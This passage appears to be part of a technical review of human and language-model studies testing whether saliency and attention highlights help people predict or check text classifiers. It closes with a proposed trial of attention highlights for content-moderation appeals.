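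Such successes were rare. Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 responses from 32 students, some of whom took the test twice. LIME improved the students' predictions by 11 points on tables of personal data, but by only 1 point on film reviews, with a margin of error of almost 10 points. None of the five explanation methods clearly helped across both tests on text. The margins of error are wide enough to hide a useful effect, and participants said they had trouble remembering what they had learned.

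Arora and colleagues tried to make the test easier to pass. They alternated training and test examples, and let participants edit a hotel review and watch the prediction change. Participants tried to lower the model's confidence without changing the experience the review described. They saw highlights during training but not during the test, except for a control group that never saw any.

For a BERT classifier, neither LIME nor integrated gradients helped participants predict the output or lower the model's confidence during the test. Arora and colleagues also trained a simple linear model to imitate BERT, and information from that model, including a list of its most influential words, did help. People may therefore learn more from a general account of which words matter than from heatmaps of individual texts.

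They also tested a linear classifier, and the highlights helped most while participants could see them. During training, participants with highlights changed the prediction for 37% of reviews, compared with 8% in the control group. In the test, without highlights, the figures were 16% and 15%. A moderator who sees highlights on every post is in a situation more like the training phase, so a test without them may underestimate their practical value.

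None of these experiments included attention weights. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, studied a classifier of bird photographs and used "attention" to mean heatmaps over pixels, from methods such as LIME. They divided 180 people into nine groups, one of which saw no explanations, and measured trust by whether participants could tell which images the model would classify correctly. None of the five heatmap methods did significantly better than no explanation. Explanations based on concepts, such as stripes, or on what would have to change for a different prediction, did significantly better. The study is evidence against heatmaps as a format for non-experts, but it provides little evidence about attention weights in text.

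### Guessing from the highlighted words alone

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) did include attention weights in *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing*. They showed 800 crowd workers only the words that an explanation of a BERT classifier ranked highest, with dots replacing the rest, and asked them to label the text. The first two columns of numbers below give overall scores for texts that the model had classified correctly. These scores are averages over displays of 5 to 40 words, with more weight on the shorter, harder ones. The last two columns show how many of 100 film reviews the workers labelled correctly from five words.

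| Words chosen by | IMDB, overall | AG News, overall | IMDB, five words, model right | IMDB, five words, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 82 | 82 | 74 | 21 |
| Gradient | 80 | 73 | 75 | 33 |
| Attention, all layers | 79 | 77 | 66 | 15 |
| Attention, last layer | 67 | 73 | 53 | 12 |
| DeepLIFT | 54 | 68 | 52 | 29 |
| Input times gradient | 52 | 72 | 46 | 28 |
| Random choice | 43 | 64 | 25 | 19 |
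| LIME | 39 | 63 | 30 | 14 |

Both versions of attention did significantly better than random words on the two datasets, while DeepLIFT, input times gradient and LIME did not. LIME's result is surprising because LIME came first on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency in the earlier removal tests on BERT that Lu and colleagues cite. Other settings might have helped LIME, since it is sensitive to how many altered copies it samples and Lu and colleagues used default settings for every method.

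The good result for attention is mostly evidence of plausibility. Workers were guessing the true label, and in the main experiment the model had predicted that label, so words that any reader would associate with a negative review would score well even if the model had ignored them.

The misclassified reviews could have separated the two. If an explanation is faithful, its words should lead people to the model's wrong label, so a low score in the last column might be a good sign. Attention's score falls from 66 to 15, which fits this interpretation. But workers could also answer "I don't know", and random words scored only 19, so the low score doesn't show that workers would have guessed the model's output.

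*The Explanation Game* (2020) tested how well people and machines could guess a classifier's decision from an explanation of it. Attention and removal-based methods tended to do better than gradients. The explanations in this task are supposed to reveal the decision, so the result shows that attention can pick out words that communicate a decision, but not that people could predict the classifier's next one.

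### A language model as the predictor

Simulatability studies with people are slow and have small samples. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) replaced the human participants with a language model, GPT-5-mini. They gave it a passage, a question and another model's answer, and asked it to predict that model's answer to a second question about the same passage. They compared its accuracy with and without an explanation of the first answer, using 1,204 pairs of questions and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

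Some explanations were attributions in words, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", and others were the models' own accounts. The table gives the range of gains across the three models.

| Explanation | Gain in exactly correct predictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Highest-scoring token | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| Highest-scoring sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Top-scoring text, reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
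| Model's justification after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Model's step-by-step reasoning before answering | 18.4 to 24.0 |

Step-by-step reasoning helped most, but much of its benefit extended to predicting other models' answers. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24 points and of the other two models' answers by an average of 18. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from information about the passage, for example that it doesn't contain the answer.

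The results are only weak evidence about human users. A language model can refer back to a long explanation while making a prediction, whereas Hase and Bansal's students struggled to remember theirs. Hong and Roth acknowledge that they don't know how closely language models' predictions match people's. They also left out attention-based methods, partly because of the dispute over faithfulness. Still, the gap between sentences and tokens is large enough that it would make sense to try highlighting whole sentences for people.

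### Doing a real task

*Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (Carton, Mei and Resnick, 2020) is the closest test of attention in moderation. Participants each read 48 comments and predicted what share of people would call each one toxic, choosing among four ranges. The highlights came from a "hard attention" model, in which one network selects words and another predicts from only those words. To test whether highlights help people catch errors, Carton and colleagues included many comments that the model got wrong.

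They assigned 80 people to each of six conditions. The table shows the four main ones. "Too low" means participants underestimated how many people would call the comment toxic.

| Participants saw | Correct | Too low | Too high | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 54.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.2 |
| Comment and highlights | 51.4% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.8 |
| Comment and model's prediction | 52.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.9 |
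| All three | 52.4% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 10.0 |

Highlights didn't significantly change accuracy, but when shown without the model's prediction, they significantly increased underestimates and reduced overestimates. A likely reason is that the model tends to highlight nothing in comments it considers harmless, so a toxic comment that the model missed looks harmless. Highlights also offset the extra time people spent when they saw a prediction, but people were no faster than with the comment alone.

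Ordinary attention could cause the opposite mistake. Its weights always sum to 1, so a heatmap that shades words relative to the largest weight will highlight something in every post, including posts the model should not have removed.

### A trial for the moderation case

A platform that is considering attention highlights for appeals could run the following trial.

Twenty-four moderators who already handle appeals each review 800 removed posts. A separate panel first decides whether each removal was right, without seeing the model's score or any highlights. Half of the removals are wrongful, so a moderator who always agrees with the model will score 50%. Each moderator needs about four hours, assuming 18 seconds per post, the approximate average in the Snapchat study.

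**Conditions.** Each moderator reviews 200 posts in each condition:

- no highlights
- attention highlights
- dummy highlights on randomly chosen words
- highlights from the attribution method that did best in removal tests on this model

The posts rotate so that each appears in every condition and no moderator sees the same post twice. The order of the conditions also varies between moderators. All highlights cover the same number of words and use the same shading.

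The trial includes dummy highlights because any highlighting might make moderators read more carefully, but dummy highlights can also do harm. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an image study in which people were worse at predicting a classifier's output with uninformative heatmaps than with no explanation. Attention could therefore do better than dummy highlights and still be worse than no highlights, so the trial needs to compare it with both.

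If the budget allows, a fifth condition could use passages marked by people, to show how much high-quality highlights could help. *BiasX* (2023), a study of toxic posts, included both expert-written and machine-generated explanations to test how much the quality of an explanation matters.

The main measure is how often moderators agree with the panel, calculated separately for rightful and wrongful removals. The secondary measure is time per post. Each condition yields 4,800 decisions. If moderators are right about 80% of the time, the margin of error for a difference between two conditions is about 1.6 percentage points, or 2.3 for wrongful removals alone. Both margins would be somewhat larger after allowing for differences in how moderators respond to highlights.

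A single accuracy figure could hide a serious problem. Suppose moderators without highlights make the right decision on 80% of both kinds of removal. With attention highlights, they correctly uphold 86% of rightful removals but overturn only 74% of wrongful ones. Accuracy in the trial is 80% with or without highlights. If 10% of real appeals concern wrongful removals, accuracy in practice would rise from 80% to about 85%, but wrongly rejected appeals would rise from 20 to 26 per 1,000.

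**Results that would count against attention.** The platform should fix these before the trial begins:

- Moderators overturn fewer wrongful removals with attention highlights than with none, even if they work faster.
- Attention highlights improve neither accuracy nor speed by enough to matter, for example by 3 points or one second per post.
- Attention highlights do no better than dummy highlights, in which case the weights are not the source of any benefit.
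- The other attribution method does clearly better, in which case attention may help but the platform has no reason to choose it.

High ratings from moderators should not override any of these results.

If the platform also wants moderators to report faults in the model, it needs to add a prediction test. Moderators would see a removed post, with or without its highlights, and predict whether the model would also remove an edited version shown without highlights. Half of the edits should change the model's decision. If attention highlights don't improve these predictions, the platform could still use them as a reading aid, but it shouldn't present them to moderators or users as the model's reasons.
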